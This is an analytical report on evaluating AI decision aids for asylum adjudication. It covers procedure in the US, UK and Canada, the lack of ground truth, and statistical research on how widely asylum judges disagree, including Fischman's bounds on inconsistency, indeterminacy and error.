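# Evaluating and overseeing AI decision aids when human adjudicators disagree: the case of asylum

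## How asylum claims are decided and what AI aids do

Asylum is the protection that a state gives to a foreigner who has reached its territory and would risk persecution at home. Nearly 150 states have joined the 1951 Refugee Convention or its 1967 Protocol, and each must apply the treaty's definition of a refugee to applicants one at a time. Civil servants decide these claims in some places, and judges or tribunal members do in others. This report calls them all adjudicators. They have far more files than they have time for. *Affirmative Asylum Referrals Without Interview* (2026), a rule from U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services, reports 1,434,145 applications waiting at that agency alone. Governments have started to give adjudicators software that summarizes, searches, compares or ranks such files. This software is a decision aid as long as a person still issues the decision.

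AI decision aids are hard to evaluate in asylum because adjudicators often disagree about similar claims, and hardly anyone finds out afterwards which of them was right. An evaluator can have some adjudicators work with an aid and others without it, but cannot tell which group decided more cases correctly.

### From interview to appeal

Mariam, an invented claimant, is a schoolteacher. She says that police in her country held her for eleven days and beat her after she helped to organise a strike, and that officers have come to her mother's door twice since she left. She has a passport and a union card but no document recording her arrest, because the police didn't give her one.

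Suppose an asylum seeker flies to the United States on a visa and applies before anyone tries to deport her. For decades, a USCIS asylum officer would then have interviewed her with no opposing lawyer present. The officer could grant asylum. An officer who decided against her would deny the claim if she still had lawful status, and would otherwise refer her to immigration court, which is part of the Justice Department. A judge there considers the claim again. CGRS's *Immigration Equality et al. v. Mullin* (2026), a case page from lawyers at the Center for Gender and Refugee Studies, stresses that court is very different from the interview, because a government attorney cross-examines the applicant, who is also fighting deportation, often without a lawyer. Appeals go to the Board of Immigration Appeals and then to the federal appeals courts. People already in deportation proceedings generally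 skip the officer and start with the judge.

Under a rule in effect since 28 July 2026, an officer may refer Mariam's claim without interviewing her if the file suggests that she is ineligible or does not merit asylum as a matter of discretion. A grant still requires an interview. USCIS estimates that it may refer about 132,000 new claims a year this way, and that the rule could affect up to 444,724 claims in the backlog, 31 per cent of the total. The agency concedes that officers may refer some people they could have granted asylum, but expects this to be rare because an officer still reviews the file. Nobody will be able to check that forecast case by case, because the interview that might have changed the officer's mind never takes place. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS allows asylum officers to bypass some interviews* (2026) points to a footnote in the rule under which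 judges may also deny some of these claims without a hearing. CGRS and its co-counsel asked a federal court on 19 August 2026 to vacate the rule.

In the United Kingdom, a ministry, the Home Office, makes the first decision. Staff take basic details at a screening interview and ask about the reasons for the claim at a longer one, and then a caseworker decides. If Mariam is refused, she can usually appeal to a judge of the First-tier Tribunal, who looks at the facts afresh. The Upper Tribunal deals with errors of law. In Canada, a tribunal makes the first decision. An official checks only whether Mariam may make a claim, and the Refugee Protection Division of the Immigration and Refugee Board, which is independent of the ministry, decides it. If she loses, she can usually go to the Board's Refugee Appeal Division, which works mostly from the written record, and then, with the court's permission,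 to the Federal Court.

In all three countries, the early record of an applicant's claim stays with her case. If she tells the first interviewer that the police held her for eleven days and later tells a judge nine, the judge may well have both numbers. An aid that condenses or marks up the first interview can therefore influence people who never used it.

### The test and the standard of proof

To be a refugee under the Convention, Mariam must be outside her own country and have a well-founded fear of persecution there because of her race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. She must also be unable to turn to her own state for protection, or unwilling to because of that fear. A strike organiser would normally rely on political opinion. If the police beat her only to extort money, she might not be a refugee, even if she were in just as much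 danger.

Under US law, an application filed more than a year after arrival fails unless changed or extraordinary circumstances excuse the delay. People who have committed certain crimes or firmly resettled in another country are ineligible. Applicants who show past persecution are presumed to have a well-founded fear, and an adjudicator can set aside that presumption only on finding that circumstances have fundamentally changed or that the applicant could reasonably move to a safe part of their home country. Asylum is also discretionary, so an officer may deny it to someone who meets every requirement, although USCIS accepts that this would generally be inappropriate when no negative factor weighs against the claim.

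The law also changes. Frankel (2025), in *A Role for Artificial Intelligence in a Politicized Immigration World*, follows the US treatment of people fleeing domestic violence. In 2014 the Board of Immigration Appeals held that some of them could qualify for asylum. An attorney general overruled the Board in 2018, a successor restored its position in 2021, and another reversed it again in 2025. The correct decision on the same woman's claim, with the same evidence, could therefore have depended on the year.

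Adjudicators can accept an asylum claim with less certainty than most people would guess. UNHCR's *Note on Burden and Standard of Proof in Refugee Claims* (1998), guidance from the UN refugee agency, treats refugee status as a question of likelihood, not certainty. The US Supreme Court held in *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987) that a fear can be well-founded even if persecution is less likely than not, and gave a 10 per cent chance as an example. British judges settled on "a reasonable degree of likelihood", and Canadian judges on a "reasonable chance".

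Britain has since split the question in two. Under section 32 of the *Nationality and Borders Act 2022*, the adjudicator first decides, on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), whether the claimant has a characteristic that could cause a fear of persecution, or the persecutor believes they do, and whether the claimant really is afraid. The lower standard then applies only to the risk on return, as the law firm Kingsley Napley (2022) explains. A caseworker who thinks it 40 per cent likely that Mariam was a union activist, or that the police took her for one, must therefore reject that claim, however badly the police treat activists.

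The decision therefore depends heavily on whether the adjudicator believes the applicant. UNHCR acknowledges that adjudicators often have only the applicant's statements to compare with what they know about the country. It wants them to consider whether the account is coherent and plausible, whether it fits known facts, and whether any documents support it. It also warns that trauma and time damage memory, so vague dates and small contradictions should not decide a claim, and an applicant whose account is coherent overall should get the benefit of the doubt. UNHCR does not specify how much weight each of these considerations should get. If an applicant says eleven days in one interview and nine in the next, one adjudicator may attribute the difference to ordinary forgetting while another suspects a made-up story, and both can find support in the guidance.

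### Why nobody learns the right answer

Ground truth is the correct answer to a case, known independently of the people or systems being tested. It is almost never available in asylum cases. If Mariam wins, she stays, and nobody sees what the police would have done to her. If she loses, she may remain without status, move to a third country or go home, and governments rarely track the people they return. Human rights groups have traced some who came to harm. But those cases come to light because of the harm, and nobody has a matching record of people who returned safely, so the known cases can't be used to calculate how often returned people are harmed.

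Tracking everyone could not show whether individual decisions were right, because the standard of proof is so low. If a hundred claimants each face a 10 per cent risk of persecution, then on the Supreme Court's example all of them could have a well-founded fear. Yet if all were sent back, about ninety would come to no harm. So a follow-up study that found Mariam safe would not show that the refusal was right. Tracking could still usefully test whether adjudicators judge risk well across large groups of similar people.

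Whether the police detained her, by contrast, is a fact about the past. But the government she fled has any records of it, and requesting them could put her mother in danger.

In bail cases, by contrast, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, partly by predicting whether the defendant would offend again. Suppose a court releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and the police re-arrest 140 of them before trial. Researchers then know that the re-arrest rate among the 700 is 20 per cent, but they have no outcome for the other 300, who stayed in jail. Statisticians call such outcomes selective labels because they are observed only for people who received one of the possible decisions. A model trained on the 700 may be badly wrong about the 300, especially if the judge jailed them for something not recorded in the file, such as a relative's remark in the courtroom.

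Still, 700 outcomes are a lot of data, even if re-arrest is an imperfect measure of reoffending. An asylum authority that grants 400 of 1,000 claims and refuses 600 could at most observe what happens to the refused people it actually sends home, and in practice it usually doesn't observe even that. It does have appeal results, but each is just another adjudicator's opinion.

### What the aids put in front of the adjudicator

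The simplest aid is a summary. The transcript of Mariam's interview might run to dozens of pages, and a language model can cut it to one or two. A similar aid answers a caseworker's questions, perhaps about how the police treat striking teachers, using country reports or policy documents. The Home Office has given asylum caseworkers both kinds of tool. Somebody can check a summary against the transcript, or an answer against the documents it draws on. The main danger is what the tools leave out. If the summary omits the second visit to her mother's house, the caseworker loses the best evidence that the police are still interested in Mariam.

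A similarity flag, by contrast, directs suspicion at a file. The US has one for asylum, called the Text Analytics Data Science Sentence Similarity Model. It is entry DHS-130 in the AI inventory published by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the parent of USCIS. According to *What Employers Should Know About USCIS's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a guide to the inventory from the immigration-services company Alma, the USCIS directorate for refugee and asylum work uses the model to compare the written narratives in applications and point officers to similar language across filings, which may suggest fraud or a security concern. The model makes no determination itself. An earlier DHS list, from 2022, included Asylum Text Analytics, a tool with much the same purpose that searched asylum narratives for signs of plagiarism. Refugees International sued in December 2024 to obtain records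 about that tool.

Models of this kind usually turn each sentence into a long list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, and then measure how close any two lists are. The output is a degree of resemblance, and any inference of fraud is the officer's. Suppose Mariam's account of her beating closely matches forty others. A dishonest preparer may have sold the same story to all forty-one applicants. Or one translator may have worked on all the forms, or the police in that city may beat everyone in the same way, in which case the resemblance supports her account. An officer can ask about the resemblance in an interview, but not if they refer the claim on the papers alone.

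A fourth kind of aid prioritizes files for earlier handling or closer scrutiny. The clearest US example comes from outside asylum. DHS's *DID(IT)* catalogue entry describes IMPACT, a scoring engine that identifies risk factors in immigration benefit requests before interview, so that USCIS can plan the staff and time each case will need. FedScoop reported in July 2024 that the agency's fraud directorate might also be using machine learning to decide which investigations to pursue first. Neither description mentions asylum claims. An adjudicator may not notice this kind of aid, because it affects how much time a file gets and what label it carries on arrival.

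The last type of output is a predicted outcome, a probability or recommendation that the claim should succeed or fail. For asylum decisions, this is still confined to research, where academics train models on past court records and test how well they forecast a grant or a denial. Related areas of immigration work have gone further. Mijente's *Automating Deportation* (2024), a campaign report, describes a USCIS tool called Predicted to Naturalize as recommending decisions on citizenship applications, though this is an opponent's description. Immigration officials have also used a risk tool to advise on detention. Frankel recounts how they overrode it when it favoured release, or altered it to recommend detention more often. Frankel also hopes that software could shield immigration decisions from political pressure, which is hard to reconcile with how officials treated this tool. Frankel proposes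 independent review of the tools. Without it, any protection from political pressure depends on whoever controls the settings.

General-purpose chatbots don't fit neatly into these categories because an adjudicator can use one for any of these jobs. Kocher's *AI Comes to Immigration Court* discusses a memo in which the head of the US immigration courts declined to ban generative AI in proceedings or require anyone to disclose its use, but warned adjudicators to watch for invented citations.

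Asylum accounts for a small part of the US inventory of government AI systems. Immigration Impact counted 105 active systems reported by immigration agencies in 2024, of which USCIS had 18 and border and enforcement agencies had most of the rest. The list that DHS posted in January 2026 covers more than 200 active uses across the department, most commonly for law enforcement, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that DHS classed 51 uses as "high-impact", which brings extra testing and monitoring duties, and 108 as not high-impact. Another 46 belonged to categories that federal policy presumes to be high-impact, but officials decided that they did not qualify.

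For most of those 46, DHS reasoned that the software only supports a decision, whereas the policy covers output that serves as a "principal basis" for one. An agency could claim the same exemption for nearly every decision aid. Whether a tool only supports decisions depends on what officials do with its flags or summaries, which a description of the software cannot show.

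## How far asylum judges differ

The result of an asylum claim depends considerably on who decides it, whether or not that person uses software. Researchers usually measure this with the grant rate, the share of decided claims in which an adjudicator grants asylum. The grant rate is useful in a field without ground truth because researchers can calculate it without knowing which claims deserved to succeed.

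*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) covers decisions at all four levels of the US asylum system: about 133,000 by asylum officers, 140,000 by immigration judges, 126,000 by the Board of Immigration Appeals and 4,215 by the federal appeals courts. It doesn't compare the Board's members with one another, because the Justice Department kept no statistics on how each member decided appeals. Its best evidence is on the officers and immigration judges who hear applicants in person.

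A judge who happens to hear strong claims will have a high grant rate without being lenient. "Refugee Roulette" therefore compared adjudicators who worked in the same office and decided claims from the same country, and it included only countries whose nationals often win. Grant rates still differed widely. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 per cent. In Los Angeles, one judge granted it to 9 per cent of 117 Chinese applicants and another to 81 per cent of 118. Asylum officers also differed. In one regional office, which the government labelled Region H, officers' grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from zero to 68 per cent, and one officer decided 273 Chinese claims without granting any. These differences remained even though a supervisor reviews every officer's decision before it goes out.

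Some offices were far more uniform than others. An adjudicator counted as an outlier if their grant rate was more than 50 per cent above or below their office's average. By that test, only 2 per cent of officers in Region D were outliers, against 51 per cent in Region H. But the test allows a narrower range of grant rates in offices with a low average. Region D granted 62 per cent of claims from the selected countries, so an officer there could grant anywhere between 31 and 93 per cent without counting as an outlier. Region H granted 26 per cent, so the range there was only 13 to 39 per cent. This explains part of the contrast, but it can't explain all of it, because Regions A and G had similar averages (35 and 38 per cent), yet 6 per cent of officers were outliers in A and 35 per cent in G.

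### What random assignment shows

If a court randomly assigns 1,000 new claims, 400 of them strong, among ten judges, each judge gets about 100 claims, of which roughly 40 are strong. This holds even if nobody knows which claims are the strong ones. If one judge then grants ten claims and another grants eighty, the difference must come from the judges, or from something that goes with them, because their claims were about equally strong overall. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, a 2016 report from a research centre at Syracuse University, compares this to a drug trial, with judges in place of the drugs.

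US asylum offices and immigration courts assign most claims in roughly this way. But court administrators sometimes move cases by hand to even out workloads, and a case that returns to a court usually goes back to the judge who had it first.

Luck will also produce some gaps. If fifty identical judges each decided 100 claims, with an even chance of granting each one, their highest and lowest grant rates would typically be about 22 percentage points apart. TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) covers fifty San Francisco judges who each made at least 100 asylum decisions between fiscal years 2019 and 2024. Their denial rates ranged from 1.3 to 91.6 per cent, a gap of 90 points. The gap among New York's 79 judges was 89 points.

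The gap between the highest and lowest judge is a crude measure, because it depends on only two people and tends to grow as a court hires more judges. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026), a statistical paper on disparity and agreement, recalculates the Miami and Los Angeles gaps without the highest and lowest judge in each. The Miami gap for Colombians shrinks from 83 points to 71, and the Los Angeles gap for Chinese applicants from 72 to 50, so the two most extreme judges don't account for most of the gap in either court.

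Some courts have smaller gaps between judges than San Francisco. TRAC's 2016 report found that half of applicants were in courts where the gap was 56.8 percentage points or more. Twelve of the 48 courts had gaps under 10 points, but they were mostly small, often heard only detained people, and made about 9 per cent of the decisions. In some of these courts, the gap was small because all the judges denied nearly every claim. In El Paso, for example, the most generous of five judges denied 93.7 per cent of claims.

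The government has tried to narrow these gaps. After TRAC published its first judge-by-judge figures in 2006, the attorney general ordered a review, and the immigration courts added training, mentoring and supervision. The gaps had shrunk by 2008 to 2010, but TRAC found that across sixteen courts they were on average 27 per cent wider in 2011 to 2016 than in that earlier period. The rise may be partly an artefact, because the later period was twice as long and more judges had time to reach the minimum number of decisions for inclusion.

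TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reports that judges still varied widely while the national grant rate fell from 38.2 per cent in August 2024 to 19.2 per cent a year later. By June 2026, judges were denying 94 per cent of claims, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). This steep fall makes the newest judge-by-judge figures harder to interpret, because each covers six years and random assignment gives similar claims only to judges who sit at the same time. A judge who joined in 2025 and one who left in 2022 may have very different grant rates because the law, the applicants and the pressure on the court changed in between.

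### What else could explain the gaps

Detention is a likely reason for some of the gap between judges' denial rates. Detained applicants find it harder to collect evidence, and more of them may have criminal records that rule out asylum. TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges*, which covers fiscal years 2016 to 2021, describes a New York judge who denied 27 per cent of claims in the city's main immigration court and 82 per cent after moving to its court for detained people. Combining those two courts would produce a large gap that had little to do with the judges. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues avoided this by leaving out the judges at the main detention courts in Miami and New York, and as many other detained cases as they could identify. The problem has since become harder to detect, because courts now give some judges special caseloads, such as children or recently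 arrived families. TRAC warns that this can affect its figures, so the 90-point gap in San Francisco is less clearly due to the judges than the older Miami gap.

Judges' grant rates would also differ if one judge saw far more unrepresented applicants than another. In the data that Ramji-Nogales and colleagues used, 45.6 per cent of applicants with a representative won asylum, compared with 16.3 per cent of those without. But TRAC's *Asylum Disparities Persist, Regardless of Court Location and Nationality* compares judges only on applicants who had lawyers, and the gaps are still much too large to be due to chance. However, adjusting for representation can remove part of the difference between judges that a researcher wants to measure. A judge can postpone a hearing to give the applicant time to find a lawyer, so patient judges may end up with more represented applicants.

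Differences in applicants' nationality seriously complicate comparisons between cities. According to TRAC, Chinese applicants won more than 65 per cent of their cases over two decades, while Mexicans won 15 per cent. People from the same country also tend to settle near each other. Claims can differ greatly even within one nationality. Judges denied 93 per cent of Guatemalans who spoke Kekchi, but 57 per cent of those who spoke Mam. I would therefore not rely on one of the most quoted figures in *Refugee Roulette*, that Chinese applicants won 7 per cent of cases in Atlanta and 76 per cent in Orlando.

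Those applicants were not assigned to cities at random, but random assignment within one court should give every judge a similar mix of nationalities and languages.

A judge's denial rate can change when the judge moves to another court. One judge denied just under 14 per cent of claims in San Francisco and about 95 per cent after moving to Cleveland. If harshness were a fixed trait, this could happen only if the claims in Cleveland were much weaker. Most judges who moved changed much less. TRAC found 61 judges who had served in more than one court, and the median judge's highest and lowest denial rates were about 9 percentage points apart. One judge went from 97 per cent in Las Vegas to 96 per cent in Phoenix. A grant rate therefore describes a judge in a particular court at a particular time and should not be treated as a measure of personality. Comparisons between judges in the same court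 remain valid, because differences between courts do not affect them.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, analysed more than 198,000 decisions from 1994 to 2007 in *Significant Variation Existed in Asylum Outcomes across Immigration Courts and Judges* (2008). It used regression, a method that estimates how strongly each recorded factor is associated with the outcome while holding the others constant. GAO adjusted for nationality, the period of the decision, representation, dependants and whether the applicant had filed within a year of arrival. For people who first sought asylum in deportation proceedings, it also adjusted for detention. Large differences remained. GAO estimated that in New York, applicants who had first gone to an asylum officer were 420 times as likely to win before the most generous judge as before the least generous.

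That number is an odds ratio, and it makes the difference between the judges seem larger than it is. Odds are grants divided by denials. Before any adjustment, New York's most generous judge granted 93 per cent of these claims and the least generous granted 3 per cent. The odds were 93 to 7 with the first judge and 3 to 97 with the second, and dividing one by the other gives about 430. The first judge's grant rate was only 31 times the second's. But the odds ratio between the third most generous judge and the third least generous was still 35.

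GAO's *Variation Exists in Outcomes of Applications Across Immigration Courts and Judges* (2016) estimated how likely different judges were to grant asylum to a hypothetical applicant who was average on everything GAO could measure. Between 2007 and 2014, the chance ranged from 13 to 60 per cent, depending on the judge, for an applicant who had first gone to an asylum officer, and from 11 to 68 per cent for one who first claimed asylum in deportation proceedings. GAO expected these ranges to contain 95 per cent of results, so the most extreme judges lie outside them.

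GAO could not adjust for the merits of the claims because the courts' database doesn't record them, so the regression alone can't rule out that some judges received better claims. Random assignment makes that unlikely within a court, and the regression corrects for recorded differences where the assignment was imperfect. It is unlikely that both are wrong in the same direction by 40 or 50 points.

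Judges' backgrounds explain little of the difference in their grant rates. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that female judges granted asylum more often than male judges, and that grant rates varied with judges' work before appointment. GAO, which included more factors in its 2008 model, also found that women were more likely to grant asylum, but found no significant effect of age, race, military service or earlier immigration work. In GAO's 2016 report, the difference between male and female judges appeared only in the cases of people who had first claimed asylum in deportation proceedings.

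Raman, Vera and Manna (2022) tried to measure how much of the variation is political. In *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases*, they gave nearly six million immigration court proceedings two scores. The first, cohort consistency, is the share of other judges' decisions that match a given judge's in similar cases, those with the same nationality, court and five-year period. The second, partisanship, is the share of similar cases that were decided the opposite way under a different political climate, defined by the president's party and how the state had voted. They conclude that 58.54 per cent of the variability in decisions comes from these factors and not from the merits. That figure is attributed to both scores together in the abstract, but to partisanship alone in the list of contributions.

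Neither version supports so strong a conclusion. The data don't measure the merits of the claims, and both scores are computed from the decisions they are supposed to explain. The partisanship score also lacks a baseline for how much results would differ without politics. Suppose half of the applicants of one nationality have good claims, and every judge decides every claim correctly under every president. Half of the similar cases from another political climate would still have the opposite result because the merits differ from case to case, and the score would be 0.5. Politics may well affect asylum decisions, but the score doesn't measure how much.

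Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board did not assign claims to adjudicators at random. Rehaag (2008), in *Troubling patterns in Canadian refugee adjudication*, calculated grant rates for the Board's adjudicators in 2006 and found that some accepted nearly everyone and others hardly anyone. The Board attributed such differences to the claims each adjudicator heard, since adjudicators specialised in particular regions and some handled fast-track claims from war-torn countries. Rehaag tested this explanation and found that specialisation affected grant rates but did not account for all of the variation. This is weaker evidence than the American comparisons, because a researcher can only adjust for the kinds of specialisation that the records show, but it does suggest that the problem isn't peculiar to American courts or their politics.

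### Harsh judges, hard cases and the order of the day

Adjudicators can differ in several ways, and a single grant rate does not separate them. The simplest difference is overall severity. One Miami judge granted 27 of 958 claims (3 per cent) from countries that Ramji-Nogales and colleagues selected for their high success rates, while another judge on the same court granted 75 per cent. If judges differed only in severity, they would rank claims in the same order but set different thresholds for granting asylum. Mariam, the schoolteacher with the union card, would then win before every judge whose threshold her claim exceeded.

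Adjudicators can also differ on particular kinds of claim. In Region C, only about one asylum officer in eleven was an outlier across all the selected countries. But for Indian applicants, 15 of 39 officers were outliers, and their grant rates ran from 3 to 88 per cent. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues suggest that the officers may have disagreed about how much persecution there was in India, or about how many Indian applicants were lying. Two officers with the same overall grant rate can therefore disagree about many applicants.

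Judges also differ in the evidence they require. US law lets a judge either demand documents to support credible testimony or accept that testimony alone. Judges in six courts told GAO that this kind of discretion was one reason their results differed. Mariam has no record of her arrest. One judge could believe her and still want a letter from a colleague who saw the police take her away, while another judge in the same court could grant asylum on her testimony alone.

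Adjudicators also hold beliefs about how honest people behave. In *Risk and the Reasonable Refugee*, Evans Cameron (2023) examined 303 Canadian decisions for the belief that a person in real danger flees at once, asks for protection in the first safe country and never goes back. If Mariam stayed at home for two months after her release to see her pupils through their exams, an adjudicator who holds this belief may conclude that she invented the arrest. Research on other dangers gives reason to doubt the belief. Evans Cameron cites a study of wildfires in which a resident who had lost their home recalled fearing that they would lose it and trying not to think about it.

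Evans Cameron, Herlihy and Hynie (2025), in *Investigating deception findings in Canadian refugee status rejections*, looked more broadly at how adjudicators justify finding that a claimant lied. They started with 120 rejections from 2019 and analysed the 89 that contained such a finding. Law students recorded the grounds each adjudicator gave. Refugee lawyers then judged how much easier it would be to overturn the decision if a given ground were removed. The most important grounds were inconsistencies, supporting evidence that proved little, and the claimant's response to danger. Many of these inferences also assumed that claimants understand their own minds well enough to explain, say, why they forgot a date. An adjudicator who accepts that assumption will treat a claimant who can't explain the lapse as evasive.

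The two Canadian studies establish that adjudicators rely on contestable ideas about memory and fear. They can't show how much of the gap in grant rates comes from these ideas, because neither study compares adjudicators on the same claim, and both examine written justifications, which may not reflect what persuaded the adjudicator.

Finally, the same judge may decide differently from one case to the next for reasons unrelated to the merits of either case. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2014) studied this in asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. The gambler's fallacy is the feeling that after a run of one result, the other is due. People who invent a series of coin tosses switch between heads and tails too often, because they don't expect the long runs that real coins produce. Similarly, a judge who has just granted two claims may feel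 that a third good claim in a row is unlikely, and look at the next one more sceptically. If claims arrive in random order, the last decision doesn't help predict whether the next claim is good, so any tendency to alternate is a mistake.

Chen and colleagues found this tendency in all three groups. It was stronger after longer runs, when consecutive cases were similar or close together in time, and among less experienced decision-makers and those without a strong leaning either way. They could not completely rule out another explanation, a contrast effect, in which an ordinary claim looks weak because the judge has just heard a harrowing one. Under either explanation, an applicant's result depends on the cases the judge heard before hers.

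A tendency to alternate is only one of the reasons a judge's decisions can vary from day to day. To measure their combined effect, a researcher would have to give a judge the same file twice, far enough apart that the judge didn't recognise it.

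## What disagreement reveals about error

Courts rarely give the same asylum claim to two judges, so nobody can directly count how often judges would disagree. But judges' grant rates limit how high or low that rate could be. Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, calculated those limits and used them to ask how many decisions must be wrong.

The method distinguishes three quantities. Inconsistency is the probability that two judges would decide the same randomly chosen case differently. Indeterminacy is the share of cases in which the law and the facts do not compel a single result. Error is the share of decisions that conflict with the only result the law and the facts allow. If Mariam's claim is indeterminate, one judge can grant it and another can refuse it without either making an error.

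### How far grant rates limit disagreement

Two judges can have the same grant rate whether they would agree or disagree about individual claims. Suppose a clerk randomly assigns claims to two judges in the same court, and each grants half. If both decided every claim, they might grant the same half and never disagree, or grant opposite halves and disagree about every claim. If they both tossed coins, they would disagree about half the claims.

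Now suppose one judge would grant a share *p* of claims and the other a share *q*, and let *x* be the share that both would grant. The first judge alone would grant *p* − *x* and the second alone *q* − *x*, so they disagree about *p* + *q* − 2*x* of the claims. Only *x* is unknown. It can't be larger than the smaller grant rate, so the judges disagree about at least |*p* − *q*| of the claims. If *p* and *q* add up to less than 1, the judges may have no grants in common and would then disagree about *p* + *q* of the claims. If *p* and *q* add up to more than 1, their grants must overlap by at least *p* + *q* − 1, so they disagree about at most 2 − *p* − *q*. The upper limit is therefore the smaller of *p* + *q* and 2 − *p* − *q*.

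Two Miami judges granted 5 and 88 per cent of Colombian claims. If both had decided the same claims at those rates, they would have disagreed on between 83 and 93 per cent of them, which is a narrow range. Two judges who both grant 40 per cent could disagree on anywhere from 0 to 80 per cent of claims, so a researcher learns almost nothing about their disagreement by comparing their grant rates.

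Fischman tried the formula on the US Supreme Court, where the justices vote on the same cases and their actual rate of disagreement can be checked. Between 2000 and 2009, Justice Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29 per cent of the time and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62 per cent. Those two rates alone are consistent with disagreement in anywhere from 33 to 91 per cent of cases, and the actual figure was 41 per cent.

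Disagreement equals the lower limit only if the more generous judge would grant every claim the stricter one would. Economists call this monotonicity, and it holds when judges rank claims alike and differ only in severity. Thomas and Ginsburg came fairly close, but in 4 per cent of cases Thomas took the liberal side and Ginsburg the conservative one, which raised their disagreement from the lower limit of 33 per cent to 41 per cent.

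Fischman describes how the upper limit could arise, though it sounds far-fetched because most people assume that judges have at least a similar idea of a strong case. In civil disputes, the parties tend to settle the clearest cases, so judges see mostly close ones and may rank them quite differently, even if they would have agreed about the disputes that settled. Asylum claimants can't settle, but asylum officers grant some of the strongest claims before they reach a judge, which may have a similar effect.

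With more than two judges, the same reasoning sets a minimum for how much the average pair disagrees. Fischman imagines a court of seven judges who grant 10, 20, 25, 30, 35, 50 and 60 per cent of claims. Across all pairs of these judges, the average difference in grant rates is 21 percentage points, so two judges drawn at random would disagree, on average, on at least 21 per cent of claims.

The upper limit is harder to find, because three judges cannot all disagree with one another on the same claim. If two judges always contradict a third, they always agree with each other. Disagreement is greatest when grants are spread as evenly as possible across the claims. The seven grant rates add up to 230 per cent, or an average of 2.3 grants per claim, so on the most even spread 70 per cent of claims would get two grants and 30 per cent would get three. A claim with two grants and five refusals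 splits 10 of the 21 pairs of judges, and a claim with three grants and four refusals splits 12. The weighted average is 10.6 pairs, which puts the upper limit at 50.5 per cent.

### From disagreement to error

If a claim has one right answer and two judges disagree about it, one of them is wrong. So the judges' average error rate on such claims is at least half their rate of disagreement. Fischman gets a stronger result by comparing each judge's grant rate with the share of claims that should succeed.

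Suppose the law requires granting 30 per cent of the claims before the seven judges and refusing the rest. A judge who grants 50 per cent must then wrongly grant at least 20 per cent of claims, and a judge who grants 10 per cent must wrongly refuse at least 20 per cent. The judge who grants 30 per cent could be right every time. The seven minimum error rates are 20, 10, 5, 0, 5, 20 and 30 per cent, averaging 12.9 per cent.

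Nobody knows whether 30 per cent is the correct share of claims to grant. Fischman uses it because it is the middle judge's grant rate, which gives the lowest minimum average error, 12.9 per cent. If 60 per cent of claims should succeed, the minimum rises to 27 per cent, all of it wrongful refusals. The 12.9 per cent figure also requires the middle judge to be right in every case, but that judge could just as well have granted the wrong 30 per cent of claims. The same seven grant rates are compatible with an error rate of 87.1 per cent, although Fischman considers this implausible unless the law is badly out of date or the legal system is dysfunctional or unjust.

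The opposite assumption is that none of the seven judges ever makes an error. The strictest grants 10 per cent of claims and the most generous 60 per cent, so those two disagree about at least half. If neither is wrong, the law must have permitted either result in those claims, so at least 50 per cent of the court's cases are indeterminate.

Many positions lie between these two. If the law leaves 20 per cent of claims open, a judge can grant all of the open claims or none of them without error, so the grant rates of faultless judges can differ by up to 20 points. To find the least possible error, one slides a band 20 points wide along the seven grant rates until the judges outside it miss it by as little as possible in total. A band from 20 to 40 per cent leaves out the judges at 10, 50 and 60 per cent, who miss it by 10, 10 and 20 points. Those 40 points, averaged over seven judges, make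 a minimum error rate of 5.7 per cent. Doing this for every level of indeterminacy produces what Fischman calls an indeterminacy-error curve. For the seven-judge court, it runs through these points:

| Share of claims that the law leaves open | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12.9% |
| 10% | 8.6% |
| 20% | 5.7% |
| 30% | 2.9% |
| 40% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 0% |

Given these grant rates, a combination below the curve, such as 10 per cent indeterminacy with 5 per cent error, is impossible. The grant rates don't favour any combination above the curve over another, so choosing between them depends on a view about law. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that every case has a right answer, and anyone who agrees must accept the error rate in the top row. A sceptic who thinks that the law is whatever judges decide rejects the idea of legal error, and must accept that at least half of the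 claims are open. Both can still agree on which combinations are impossible.

In asylum cases, the open questions are often about facts. The police either held Mariam for eleven days or did not, but her file may contain nothing that compels a judge to believe or disbelieve her. A judge who then refuses her claim makes no error in Fischman's sense, even if her whole account is true.

### Chinese claims in New York

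Fischman applied the method to 2,593 claims by Chinese applicants in the New York immigration court in 2003, leaving out people who first claimed asylum in deportation proceedings. Among judges with at least 50 of these claims, grant rates ran from 2 to 89 per cent and were spread fairly evenly across that range.

Two randomly chosen judges would have disagreed about between 28.8 and 51.7 per cent of the claims. Allowing for sampling variation, the range is 26.6 to 51.7 per cent. If every claim had one right answer, at least 20 per cent of the decisions were wrong. If the law allowed either answer in a fifth of the claims, at least 10 per cent of the decisions were wrong. Every decision could have been right only if the law allowed either answer in at least 84 per cent of the claims, which seems implausible for a legal test that the court applies every day.

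These numbers come from a conference draft of the 2014 article. Fischman warns there that the margins for sampling luck need correcting but expects the results to change little, so the published figures may differ slightly. The range is 23 points wide because nobody saw two judges decide the same claim, and neither the correction nor a bigger sample would change that.

Some of this disagreement is not about the merits. Fischman counted withdrawn and abandoned claims as refusals because applicants were more likely to give up when they were assigned a strict judge. Excluding those claims would have made strict judges look more lenient than they were. Under this method, a judge can be counted as having refused a claim without ever ruling on it.

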